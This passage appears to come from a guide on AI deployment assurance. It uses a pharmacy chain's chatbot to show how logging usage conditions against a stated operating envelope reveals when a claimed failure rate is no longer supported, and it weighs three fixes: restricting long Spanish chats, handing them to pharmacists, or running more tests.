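Customers can change how they use the system even when the system stays the same. For each chat, the pharmacy should log the conditions in its statement: the model name returned, the system prompt version, language, number of turns, length of pasted text, tools, temperature and filter status. Every month, it can then compare the logs with the stated ranges, mostly without anyone reading the chats.

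Suppose long Spanish chats rise to 16% of use in one month's log, above the 14% that the statement allows. In the original test, 8 of 200 such chats failed, so their true failure rate could be as high as 8%. If the extra chats replaced short English ones, the overall failure rate could then be 2.1%, just over the claimed limit of 2%. If long Spanish chats instead fail at the measured rate of 4%, the overall rate would be about 1.5%. The claim is probably still true, but the evidence no longer supports it at the level of caution the chain chose.

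The chain has three options:

- **Restrict use.** It could end Spanish chats after fewer turns. This is quick, but it gives Spanish speakers a worse service.
- **Hand over to a person.** With 100,000 chats a month, sending the excess to pharmacists would mean about 2,000 extra chats, or 67 a day.
- **Test the new condition.** If it ran another 200 long Spanish chats and 8 failed again, the upper limit for their failure rate would fall to about 6.4%. The overall rate would then be at most about 1.8%, and the chain could raise the stated limit to 16%.

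Testing is the best choice here because it's cheap and waiting a few days would probably do little harm. The chain could hand over the excess chats in the meantime, whereas a driverless car that leaves its domain may have to stop at once. For a condition with no test results, such as customers pasting in hospital letters longer than 2,000 words, the chain should restrict use or hand over the chats before testing.

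Human review also has limits. Abbas and colleagues note that reviewers have finite attention and tend to rely too much on automated suggestions. A pharmacist who receives 67 extra chats a day may start approving the assistant's drafts without checking them. Abbas and colleagues also argue that caps on severe failures should hold for each affected group, so the chain should keep improving the assistant on long Spanish chats even if the overall rate in the new tests falls back under 2%.
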